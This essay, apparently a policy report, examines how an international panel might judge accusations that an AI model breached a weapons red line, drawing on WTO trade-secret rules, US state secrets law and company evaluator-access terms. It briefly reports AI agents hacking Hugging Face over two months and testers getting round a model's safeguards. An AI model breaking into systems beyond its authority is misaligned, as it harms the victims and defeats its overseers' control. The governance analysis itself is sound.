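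The three parties therefore agreed on a few properties for the equipment to check, rather than trying to clear the inspectors. One was whether an object contained weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass. The host country would certify that the equipment leaked no secrets, and the IAEA would confirm that the readings were genuine. By 2002 the experts had completed prototypes and the text of a model agreement, but neither government put the system into use.

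Joint technical work lets rivals argue about the method before either knows which side it will hurt. The United States and China could agree this way on proxy tasks, pass marks and marking software. But this work takes years and can't replace expert judgement. Arbitration can start as soon as someone makes an accusation, but the panel has to build its technical methods from scratch. A standing roster of experts is a reasonable compromise, because its members can train on practice cases and the two governments can settle in advance which names to strike from it.

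### Two loyal votes and three neutrals

Suppose that the Corvid panel has five members. The accuser's nominee always votes for a breach and the home government's nominee always votes against one, so they cancel out and the three neutrals decide. Each neutral is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not a breach occurred, and their errors are independent. A majority is right if all three neutrals are right or exactly two are:

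0.8³ + (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6 per cent

If all three neutrals must agree, the panel finds only 51.2 per cent of true breaches. False findings also fall, from 10.4 per cent of cases without a breach to 0.8 per cent (0.2³), because all three would have to make the same mistake. Requiring four votes out of five has the same effect, since the home government's nominee will never vote to find a breach, and requiring all five means that the panel can never find one.

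The choice between these rules depends partly on what share of accusations are true. If half are, about 90 per cent of the accusations a majority panel upholds will be true. But if only 10 in every 100 are true, the panel will uphold as many false accusations as true ones, about nine of each. A panel that needs all three neutrals to agree will uphold about five true accusations and fewer than one false one, so 88 per cent of those it upholds will be true.

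Real experts' errors are unlikely to be independent, because experts may have trained in the same laboratories or relied on the same briefing. Suppose that in half of all cases the neutral experts share one opinion, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and in the other half they judge independently.

| Rule for the three neutrals | True breach found, independent errors | True breach found, half shared | False finding, independent errors | False finding, half shared |
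|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two must agree | 89.6% | 84.8% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| All three must agree | 51.2% | 65.6% | 0.8% | 10.4% |

Three matching opinions are strong evidence only if the experts reached them separately. When all three must agree, sharing opinions makes false findings 13 times as common. Adding two more neutral experts would not help much. It would raise the accuracy of a panel that decides by majority from 89.6 to 94.2 per cent if errors were independent, but only from 84.8 to 87.1 per cent if half the opinions were shared.

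Bias towards one side can be worse. If all three neutrals come from countries that depend on Halden's products, each might recognise a true breach only 60 per cent of the time. Even if they judged independently, a majority would recognise 64.8 per cent of true breaches, and all three would recognise only 21.6 per cent.

The two governments should look for neutrals with different training, employers and nationalities. Each neutral can also write an opinion and publish a cryptographic hash of it before the panel's first discussion, so that nobody can later claim to have reached independently a view they took from another member.

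The rules should also cover walkouts. If a finding needs three votes, the home government gains nothing by withdrawing its nominee, who would have voted against the finding anyway. But if the panel cannot meet without all five members, one resignation blocks the case.

### Recording dissent

A panel that publishes only its conclusion looks united, and its members are safer from pressure at home, but readers can't tell whether the finding was unanimous or narrow. Named dissents would show whether the experts split along national lines, but would put members who vote against their own government at some risk. WTO panellists' individual opinions are anonymous. This is a sensible compromise, though with five members an informed reader can often guess who wrote what. The NSABB's report on the flu papers did not say how each member voted, and an AI panel could also omit the names from its report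 and keep them in a sealed record. It should report a separate vote on each of the five propositions, because a dispute about uplift does not cast doubt on the model's identity.

### What governments have set up for AI

Allies have begun joint testing. In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes released results from their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they tested its biology, hacking and software skills, and that attempts to get around its safeguards produced "answers that should have been prevented". A panel of rivals could not count on the cooperation Anthropic gave, or on members who already share secrets, as these two governments do.

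US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the deal also included an incident channel.

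On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nothing he described would let a joint body rule on a disputed incident. But a government could use the channel for those alerts to send the hash of a sealed transcript before it accused anyone in public, and talks about testing could lead to an agreed proxy task.

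The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed the members and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with no more than two from any one country. The panel assesses published research, so it has no access to secret evidence and no power to investigate a company. It could suggest neutral experts for a breach panel, but the United States voted against the UN panel's appointment and might reject the experts it suggests.

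### What AI companies allow outsiders to see

Companies have given outsiders closer access than governments have, on terms that the companies largely set. In an early example, three outsiders investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

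The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, or 18 days. Both periods leave out most of the two months during which the agents broke into systems, according to the newspaper. The investigators also used AI models to analyse the evidence, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called that analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. A panel with 4,096 transcripts would be tempted to use AI in the same way. It will also need more than six days, since The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

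In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that these evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly.

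Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. That may not matter for a general risk assessment, but in a breach case the customer data could include the conversation in which the model gave someone help with a weapon.

METR had already reviewed a private version of an Anthropic risk report under a separate arrangement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is close to a breach finding, though "plausible" is a weak standard of proof. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, so outsiders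 cannot examine much of the basis for METR's views. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant further access, and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.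 This restriction is serious if Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) is right that the Hugging Face incident arose long before the stage when outsiders usually test models.

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition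 quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). An employee would therefore find it hard to report a breach through Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge. Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible but says the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Commercial ties are another concern. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators opposing such arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work may improve safety, but it is closer to consulting than to judging an accusation.

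No rival government would accept a panel whose members the accused company had approved. But two of Transluce's terms would suit an international panel. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will give its complete findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An international panel could also list every document that Halden or the accuser declined to provide, and give its unredacted findings to a body that neither government controls.

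## The WTO aircraft disputes and the handling of trade secrets

The United States and the European Union (EU) spent years accusing each other at the World Trade Organization (WTO) of illegally subsidising aircraft makers. The United States challenged European support for Airbus in case DS316, the EU challenged American support for Boeing in case DS353, and the WTO eventually ruled against both. Each government needed to read the trade secrets of the other's manufacturer, so the WTO's panels wrote detailed rules for sharing them.

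European governments had lent Airbus money to develop new models, and Airbus repaid it through a levy on each aircraft delivered. To prove that the loans were subsidies, the United States had to show that a commercial lender would have charged more for a loan on the same terms, so it needed the contracts. It also had to prove that the loans had cost Boeing sales, which required evidence of what each company had offered to particular airlines and at what price.

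Withholding confidential evidence could lose a case. The WTO's *Canada* (1999), a panel report on a different dispute, recounts an earlier case about Indonesia's car industry, in which the United States told the panel that it had relevant company data but never submitted it. The Indonesia panel would not force the United States to hand over the data, but it refused to accept confidentiality as an excuse for missing evidence. It decided that the United States had not proved serious harm to its interests.

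### Two tiers of secrecy

In July 2012, a panel checking whether the EU had obeyed the first Airbus ruling adopted the rules printed in the WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States*. The rules define business confidential information (BCI) as unpublished company data whose disclosure could cause harm, and highly sensitive business information (HSBI) as data whose disclosure could cause exceptional harm. The main examples of HSBI are actual prices, details of sales campaigns, business plans and production costs.

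The government that submits a document chooses its tier, but it can't put everything in the higher one, highly sensitive business information (HSBI). The loan contracts are not HSBI, except for any prices or similar details in them. A legal conclusion drawn from HSBI, such as that one company undercut another, is not secret. Governments can make price data less sensitive by turning it into an index. For example, if the average price of one model in one market falls from $80 million to $72 million, the index falls from 100 to 90. The panel treats that index as business confidential information (BCI), the lower tier.

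The opposing government may object to a document's confidentiality label, and the panel rules on the objection. If the panel thinks the label is too strict, the government that submitted the document can relax the label or withdraw the document.

| | BCI | HSBI |
|---|---|---|
| Readers from the opposing side | As few as possible, with no fixed limit | At most 30 officials and 20 outside advisers |
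| Readers from other countries that join the case | At most five per country | None |
| Where the opposing side reads it | Locked offices, including its own | Usually a locked room in the owner's diplomatic mission in Brussels or Washington; also at the WTO |
| Machines | Secure e-mail allowed, but as few electronic copies as possible | A sealed laptop or a computer with no network connection |
| What readers may take out of the room | Handwritten notes, for the other countries' readers | Handwritten notes and aggregated figures |
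| After the case | Return or destruction, except for an archive copy at the WTO | Return or destruction, including the computers' hard drives |

The outside advisers cannot be employees or agents of an aircraft maker, supplier or airline, but lawyers from an independent firm that represents a manufacturer in the dispute may qualify. Boeing's outside lawyers, but not its own staff, could therefore apply to read Airbus's prices. If a government objects to an adviser, the panel rules within ten working days.

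Each side puts highly sensitive business information (HSBI) in a separate appendix to its written arguments and delivers the appendix on a non-rewritable disc. It must also prepare a redacted version that gives "a reasonable understanding of its substance". If a side cannot summarize someone else's secret without revealing it, it can ask the owner for a summary.

The panel arranged to film the opening statements at its April 2013 hearing. The film crew had to leave before a speaker mentioned BCI, and anyone without approval to hear HSBI also had to leave before a speaker mentioned it. Both governments could then check the recording and have confidential passages deleted. The public showing began two days after the hearing opened.

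The panel's report could state conclusions based on either kind of information, but it could not disclose the information itself. The rules make each government responsible for its own people, and the duty of secrecy never expires, but the rules set no penalties for leaks.

### Why Canada refused

Canada and Brazil argued about weaker rules for protecting confidential documents in the late 1990s. Brazil claimed that a Canadian state lender was subsidising exports of regional aircraft, and the panel asked Canada for the terms of one sale. Canada wanted all confidential documents to stay at the WTO, where approved readers could take summary notes. Brazil replied that its experts could not analyse the documents properly that way. The panel let each side keep a copy in its Geneva mission, but Canada said this protection was inadequate and that it would hand over only documents the companies had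 agreed to release.

The panel asked what difference the location made, since under either set of rules only good faith would stop a reader from copying a document word for word into a notebook. Canada answered that notes are worth less than a photocopy because nobody can be sure they are accurate. An airline could use a photocopy of one manufacturer's offer to get a lower price from another, but handwritten figures would be less convincing. Canada added that leaks were punishable under its own law but not under the WTO's rules.

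Canada's concern about photocopies was reasonable, but Canada had asked the panel for special rules and then refused to comply when it disliked the ones the panel adopted. On appeal, Canada and Brazil jointly asked the WTO Appellate Body to apply the panel's rules again. It declined in June 1999 because every WTO member already had a duty to keep the proceedings confidential.

The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, had joined the case as a third party and opposed the extra rules. It argued that restricting documents to certain places would make them harder to study, and that letting another government inspect a safe in its mission would amount to waiving diplomatic immunity. The 2012 Airbus rules avoid the second objection for HSBI because the owner usually keeps the documents in its own mission.

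The Appellate Body did not accept Canada's refusal and held that governments have a duty to answer a panel's requests for information. If a government withholds evidence, the panel may draw an adverse inference, meaning it may conclude that the evidence would have hurt that government's case. The panel may not use the inference as a punishment, and other facts in the case must support it. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn an adverse inference against Canada, but it let stand the panel's decision not to.

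The refusal therefore did Canada no harm in that case. According to WTO documents, Brazil complained in a later round that Canadian officials had again refused to produce details of transactions. Canada answered that any request was premature and that much of the information was commercially sensitive.

The Appellate Body later accepted that some cases need more protection. It adopted special rules for the first Airbus appeal in 2010, and it redacted business confidential information (BCI) from its second major Airbus report, the WTO's *European Communities and Certain Member States* (2018).

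### What readers could check, and how long it took

*United States* (2019), a WTO panel report from the Boeing case, uses one symbol where the panel deleted business confidential information (BCI) and another where it omitted highly sensitive business information (HSBI). Readers can see where evidence is missing, how sensitive it was, and what kind of evidence the panel relied on. They can also follow the legal reasoning. But a reader who doubts that subsidies decided a particular sale can't check the prices.

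Governments have also published redacted versions of their arguments. One is the US Trade Representative's *Other Appellant Submission of the United States of America* (2016), from the Airbus case. An earlier American summary still describes how the Airbus loans worked and puts government lending for one model, the A380, at about $4 billion.

Countries that joined the case as third parties saw more than the public but less than the two sides. Each could have five people read the business confidential information (BCI) in the main written arguments, but none could see the highly sensitive business information (HSBI). They could comment on how the panel should interpret the law, but not on whether the most sensitive evidence supported the panel's conclusions. Most governments asked to accept a breach finding in an AI case would be in the same position.

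The disputes were slow. Lester (2011), in *The WTO EC*, counted six years from the first request for talks about Airbus to the Appellate Body's report. The next round took six years, from the panel's appointment in April 2012 to the Appellate Body's report in May 2018.

Confidentiality probably caused only a small part of the delay, since the original complaint covered about 300 alleged subsidies over almost 40 years. Four of the seven main procedural rulings in the 2012 round concerned confidential material. In one, the panel considered whether the United States had to return or destroy secret files from the first case. Another dealt partly with an EU allegation that Americans had gained unauthorised access to its data. But the panel decided three of the four within 15 days of the EU's first request. Preparing redacted versions and visiting reading rooms during office hours would have taken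 more time than these disputes.

The system was workable enough for another panel to adopt both tiers in a later Boeing case, DS487, as the WTO's *United States* shows.

### Using the tiers for AI evidence

Internal test results fit the WTO's system best. If Halden had tested Corvid 3 for dangerous abilities, its scores could be classed as business confidential information (BCI), and its questions and scoring methods as highly sensitive business information (HSBI). The conclusion that the model passed a threshold would be public, like a legal conclusion drawn from secret prices.

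Training data also fits the BCI and HSBI categories fairly well. Maienza, in *Trade secrets in the AI era*, points out that an AI company's advantage often lies in how it trains its systems rather than in its source code. A list of data sources could therefore be BCI, while the proportions and filtering methods could be HSBI. Nobody could read all the data, but experts could search it, as the software on the sealed laptops allowed in the aircraft cases. A panel's experts could use a larger offline machine to look for weapons research in Halden's data without taking a copy.

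The WTO's procedures for protecting trade secrets are a poor fit for model weights. Someone who steals Corvid 3's weights can run the model at once, whereas a stolen price list goes out of date and a rival still has to work out how to use it. Experts would also learn almost nothing from reading the weights, which are billions of numbers, without running the model. Halden should give the panel a hash of the weights and keep the file out of the evidence, while testers run the model on a guarded machine.

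An expert can steal a safeguard design or training method by remembering it. Canada's argument about photocopies does not apply here, because an engineer can test a remembered method by trying it, whereas an airline cannot easily confirm a rival's price from someone's notes. The WTO rules exclude people who work for the industry during the case, but they do not stop an adviser from joining a manufacturer afterwards. Because AI experts often move between companies, a panel should make its readers wait, perhaps for two years, before they join a competitor.

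The panel should also approve far fewer readers. If 50 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a method, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent. With five readers, it would be about 5 per cent. Halden's safeguard settings should go only to the panel's own engineers, not to the accusing government, as they would under the WTO rules.

A bigger weakness is that both tiers depend on harm to the company that owns the information, and disclosing a weapon plan might not harm Halden's business. Hazardous evidence therefore needs a separate category. Returning all evidence to its owner after the case would also be unsuitable, because the accusing government might own a transcript that it should no longer have.

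The right to withdraw a document could also help the accused hide evidence. If Halden lost an argument about the label on its filter logs, it could withdraw them. The panel should then be able to infer that the filter was off, if other evidence pointed the same way. But it could not infer that Corvid 3 had given real help with a weapon, because that depends on what the model produced. An AI panel should therefore let the parties withdraw only documents that it did not request.

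### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires regulators, and others who help apply the Act, to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets such as source code. Regulators may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it.

The WTO rules set out how two opponents can study the same secret, while Article 78 of the Act mostly covers how a regulator handles a company's files. Article 78 doesn't create tiers of access, reading rooms or a way for an accuser's experts to see the evidence. *Recital 167* of the Act lists trade secrets beside effective enforcement, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings, but doesn't set an order of priority for when they conflict.

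Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this favours companies. Regulators have to meet the "strictly necessary" standard, which the Act doesn't define, while a company can often block access just by claiming confidentiality. The criticism is fair if regulators accept such claims unchecked. It is a weaker objection to the standard itself, since a regulator investigating Corvid 3's filters has no obvious need for Halden's entire training set.

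The aircraft panels dealt with vague claims of secrecy by making the owner mark the exact words or figures that needed protection and provide a usable summary, and by ruling quickly on objections. European regulators could ask Halden for the same markings and summary. They would also have to treat the logs as necessary until Halden had no appeals left.

A foreign government could not use Article 78 to demand Halden's files. The Commission and EU countries may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if an agreement guarantees adequate protection. Rival governments would need to negotiate that agreement before either had an accusation to make.

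## American court rules for state secrets

At the WTO, a panel may draw an inference against a government that withholds evidence. American courts have opposite rules for criminal and civil cases when the government withholds a state secret. In a criminal trial, the government can lose part or all of its case under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 (CIPA). In a civil lawsuit, the government can claim the state secrets privilege, which removes the evidence from the case and often causes the person suing to lose. If the American government accused an AI developer, the rules that applied would depend largely on which side brought the case.

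### When the government prosecutes

Before 1980, defendants who knew official secrets could threaten to reveal them at trial unless prosecutors dropped the charges. This tactic, called graymail, worked partly because prosecutors couldn't tell in advance how much the judge would let the defendant reveal. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA), the judge decides that before the trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* calls the act a procedural statute that does not change the defendant's substantive rights.

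Suppose American law made it a crime to cross the weapons line, and prosecutors charged Halden over Corvid 3. Halden's defence is that the tester supplied half the solution, and only the classified transcript can prove it. The case would go through four steps.

1. **Notice.** Halden tells the court and the prosecutors in writing which classified material it expects to reveal. If it fails to do so, the judge can exclude the material.
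2. **A closed hearing.** The judge decides whether the transcript is relevant and admissible. The public has to stay out, but Halden's lawyers take part, although the judge may admit only lawyers with a security clearance. Some courts also weigh national security at this stage.
3. **Substitutes.** The government can offer a summary of the transcript or a statement admitting what it would tend to prove, for example that the tester's prompts contained four of the seven steps. Under the U.S. Code, the judge must accept a substitute that gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make a defence.
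4. **Refusal.** If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, Halden may not reveal the transcript. The judge then dismisses the charges, unless a lesser sanction would be fairer. The judge can drop some of the charges, exclude a witness's testimony or decide a disputed issue against the government.

A good admission might help Halden more than the transcript would, because prosecutors could not dispute it afterwards. The lesser sanctions could also hurt the government more than they seem to. For instance, a ruling against it on uplift alone would defeat the accusation.

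*U.S. v. Libby* illustrates steps two and three. Lewis Libby, Vice President Cheney's former chief of staff, faced charges of lying about the leak of a CIA officer's identity. He wanted to show that he had been preoccupied with secret security work and had forgotten some conversations. The judge first decided which classified documents he could use, then began hearings in November 2006 on whether the government's substitutes would let him make his defense equally well. A jury convicted him in 2007.

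The prosecution of Joseph Fernandez ended at step four. Fernandez had run the CIA's station in Costa Rica, and prosecutors accused him of lying about secret American aid to Nicaraguan rebels. In 1989 the judge ruled that his defence needed certain classified details and that the proposed substitutes were inadequate. The Attorney General refused to release the details, so the judge dismissed the case. The act could let a guilty person go free in this way, but it is meant to ensure that nobody goes to prison because the government withheld evidence the defence needed.

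The act protects defendants less well at an earlier stage, when prosecutors are handing over evidence. Prosecutors can privately ask the judge to let them remove or summarise classified items. The judge must then work out what might help the defence, though the judge may have heard little of the defence's case. In the Corvid case, a judge without scientific training might not realise that one line in a prompt gave the tester's model the crucial step.

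CIPA would also cover only part of the Corvid file. The government could classify a weapon plan from its own test, but Halden's filter design is a trade secret and would need an ordinary protective order.

### The Reynolds accident report

The state secrets privilege got its modern form from a lawsuit over a plane crash. In October 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Three civilian engineers were among the dead, and their widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused to give the report to them or to the trial judge, who therefore treated the negligence as proven and awarded damages.

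The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 1953 without any of the justices reading the report. *United States v. Reynolds* (Vinson, 1953) requires the head of the department to claim the privilege formally after considering the matter personally. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but once the judge accepts it, no amount of need can overcome it. Vinson thought the widows' need was fairly weak because they could still question the surviving crew members.

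The ruling also removed the penalty for withholding the evidence. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, the trial judge's penalty had made the government liable in a way that Congress never agreed to when it allowed such suits. Vinson accepted that a government prosecuting someone should not hide evidence that might help the defence, but he thought this reasoning did not apply when the government was the defendant.

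The widows settled for about three-quarters of the original award. The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. The report described an engine fire and missing heat shields but gave no details of the secret equipment. The families went back to court, claiming that Air Force officials had lied in their sworn statements to conceal the cause of the crash. The government denied this (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004).

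An appeals court rejected the fraud claim in 2005. It reasoned that the officials could have meant that the report would reveal how the B-29 worked, even if it contained nothing about the equipment on board. That reading is possible, since the Air Force still flew the bomber, but the Soviet Union had already built a copy. The court had to decide only whether the officials had committed fraud, not whether the report was dangerous in 1953. A judge could have looked into the danger at the time by reading the report.

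### Cases that ended without a trial

In Reynolds, the Supreme Court excluded the secret evidence but let the widows continue their lawsuit without it. Later courts have sometimes dismissed the whole lawsuit. They do this when the plaintiffs cannot prove their claim without the secret, when the defendant needs it for a valid defence, or when a trial would put it at too much risk even if nobody introduced it as evidence.

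The last of these reasons decided *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* in 2010. Five men sued Jeppesen, a subsidiary of Boeing, saying it had arranged flights on which the CIA took them to other countries to be tortured. The government stepped in to claim the privilege, and a federal appeals court in California dismissed the suit by six votes to five before Jeppesen had answered the allegations. The majority suggested that the government or Congress could compensate the men instead, but neither had to.

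Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a criminal investigation in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him in Poland. In March 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court still upheld the privilege, because the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented and argued that the court should not protect something so widely known. The majority's distinction between public knowledge and official confirmation matters for intelligence sources and methods, because a foreign service may cooperate only if the United States never confirms that it did. The distinction has little relevance to hazardous evidence, because a weapon plan that is already public is equally dangerous whether or not a government confirms it.

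A day later, the court ruled on *FBI v. Fazaga*, a suit by Muslims in California who said the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. They relied on a surveillance law that lets judges examine secret evidence in private. The court held unanimously that this law does not replace the privilege, but left open whether the privilege should end the case.

### Who pays for secrecy

The two sets of rules give a government different reasons to claim that something is dangerous. Suppose a government values winning a case at 10 units, and disclosing a transcript would do 3 units of damage. If it is prosecuting under CIPA and the transcript would secure a conviction, it should disclose the transcript, because a net gain of 7 is better than the zero it gets by dropping the case. If disclosure would do 15 units of damage, it should drop the case. An official who claims 15 units of damage when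 the true figure is 3 therefore gives up a conviction that was worth the disclosure.

Now suppose the government is the defendant in a civil suit and the transcript would make it lose. Withholding the transcript avoids both the loss of 10 and the damage of 3. If the transcript were harmless, withholding it would still be worth 10, so the privilege gives the government a motive to claim a danger that doesn't exist. Only officials' honesty or a sceptical judge can counter that motive.

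For an AI developer, the outcome depends on how the government acts on its accusation:

- **The government sues Halden for a fine.** If it withholds the transcript, it has to prove the five propositions without it. The privilege costs the accuser, much as CIPA would. But Halden may need the transcript too, and could lose a good defence.
- **The government blacklists Halden, and Halden sues.** Halden now has to make the case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute between the Navy and two aircraft makers, the Supreme Court said that if secrets prevent a court from judging such a contract dispute, it should leave both sides where they were when the suit began. If a court applied that rule here, Halden would stay on the blacklist.
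- **Someone harmed by Corvid 3 sues Halden, and the government steps in.** As in Jeppesen, secrecy could defeat the victim, and Halden would benefit even if it had crossed the red line.

A government with a weak case based on secret evidence would therefore do better to blacklist a company than to prosecute it. A panel judging an AI breach could remove that advantage by holding secrecy against the accuser, whichever side starts the case. If the accuser withholds evidence and offers no adequate substitute, the panel should treat the claim it was meant to support as unproved. But the panel should not penalise an accuser for keeping a weapon plan from the public if the panel and Halden's cleared experts can examine it. An ordinary American trial is public, so prosecutors often have to choose between publishing a secret and losing it as evidence. A closed panel would let an accuser use the secret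 as evidence without publishing it.

### Secret filings in the TikTok case

When a company challenges an official decision, the government sometimes tries to show the judges classified evidence while keeping it from the company. This method fits neither model. The state secrets privilege at least stops both sides from using a secret, whereas this method lets the government rely on evidence that the company has no chance to answer.

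The government did this in the litigation over a 2024 law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app or face a U.S. ban. At the Supreme Court hearing in January 2025, Gorsuch objected that the government had given TikTok's lawyers no way to review the evidence. He noted that American courts can give lawyers access and that allied countries often do, according to Straight Arrow News' *Supreme Court justices express concern about ‘secret evidence’ in TikTok case*. Some of those countries use special advocates. A lawyer for TikTok users said that the lower court had decided the case on the public record alone.

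The Supreme Court upheld the law a week later in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), and it also set the classified filings aside. *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion. He was pleased that the court had not considered the filings, and wrote that attempts to bring secret evidence into court "present obvious constitutional concerns". Bloomberg Law's *Gorsuch in TikTok Opinion Calls for Action on Secret Evidence* reports that he also asked Congress or the judiciary's rules committee to address the problem.

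The government won without its secret evidence, which suggests that it could have left that evidence out. But the case was easier to win with public evidence than a breach case would be. The government had to show that Chinese control of the app created a serious risk, and it could do so with public facts about the data TikTok collects. It did not have to prove that anyone had already misused the data. An accuser who says that Corvid 3 gave real help with a weapon has to prove that this happened, and the best evidence may be secret.

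### Anthropic and the supply-chain designation

In February 2026, the US government accused the AI developer Anthropic of being a danger to national security. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War (the Pentagon) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In response, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered agencies and defence contractors to stop dealing with the company. Hegseth also designated it a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Congress wrote one of those laws mainly to stop hostile suppliers from sabotaging military systems.

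The California case involved no classified record. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government put its whole administrative record on the public docket, and its entire rationale was in a four-page memo. In the other case, before the federal appeals court in Washington, the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page lists no classified or sealed filing up to 22 April, though there may have been one later.

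Anthropic still had to sue before it saw the government's reasons. It filed both cases on 9 March and received the formal determination, dated 3 March, on 19 March, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The California court held that when there is no emergency, the government must show a company the unclassified basis for such a label before imposing it. The law let the department limit disclosure, but the department offered no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from giving notice.

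Once the memo was public, Anthropic could point out a serious mistake in it. It warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's staff explained under oath that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after the military has installed it. The government did not dispute this and dropped that part of its argument. If judges had read the memo in private, they might have believed it, because the error concerned how Claude works and no one in the room would have had a reason to correct it.

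The California judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. A month later, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second law defines risk more broadly. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. Anthropic openly admits to this training, so the government did not need secret evidence to win. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

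### Over-classification, deference and delay

Critics of both systems say that officials classify far too much. One of them, Erwin Griswold, argued for the government in 1971 that newspapers should not publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had seen no trace of harm from their publication, and that officials who classify documents worry mostly about embarrassment. The usual reply is that harmless details can combine to expose a source, but this risk rarely justifies withholding a whole file. CIPA does not let a judge overrule a classification, so it depends on the threat of dismissal to make officials reconsider.

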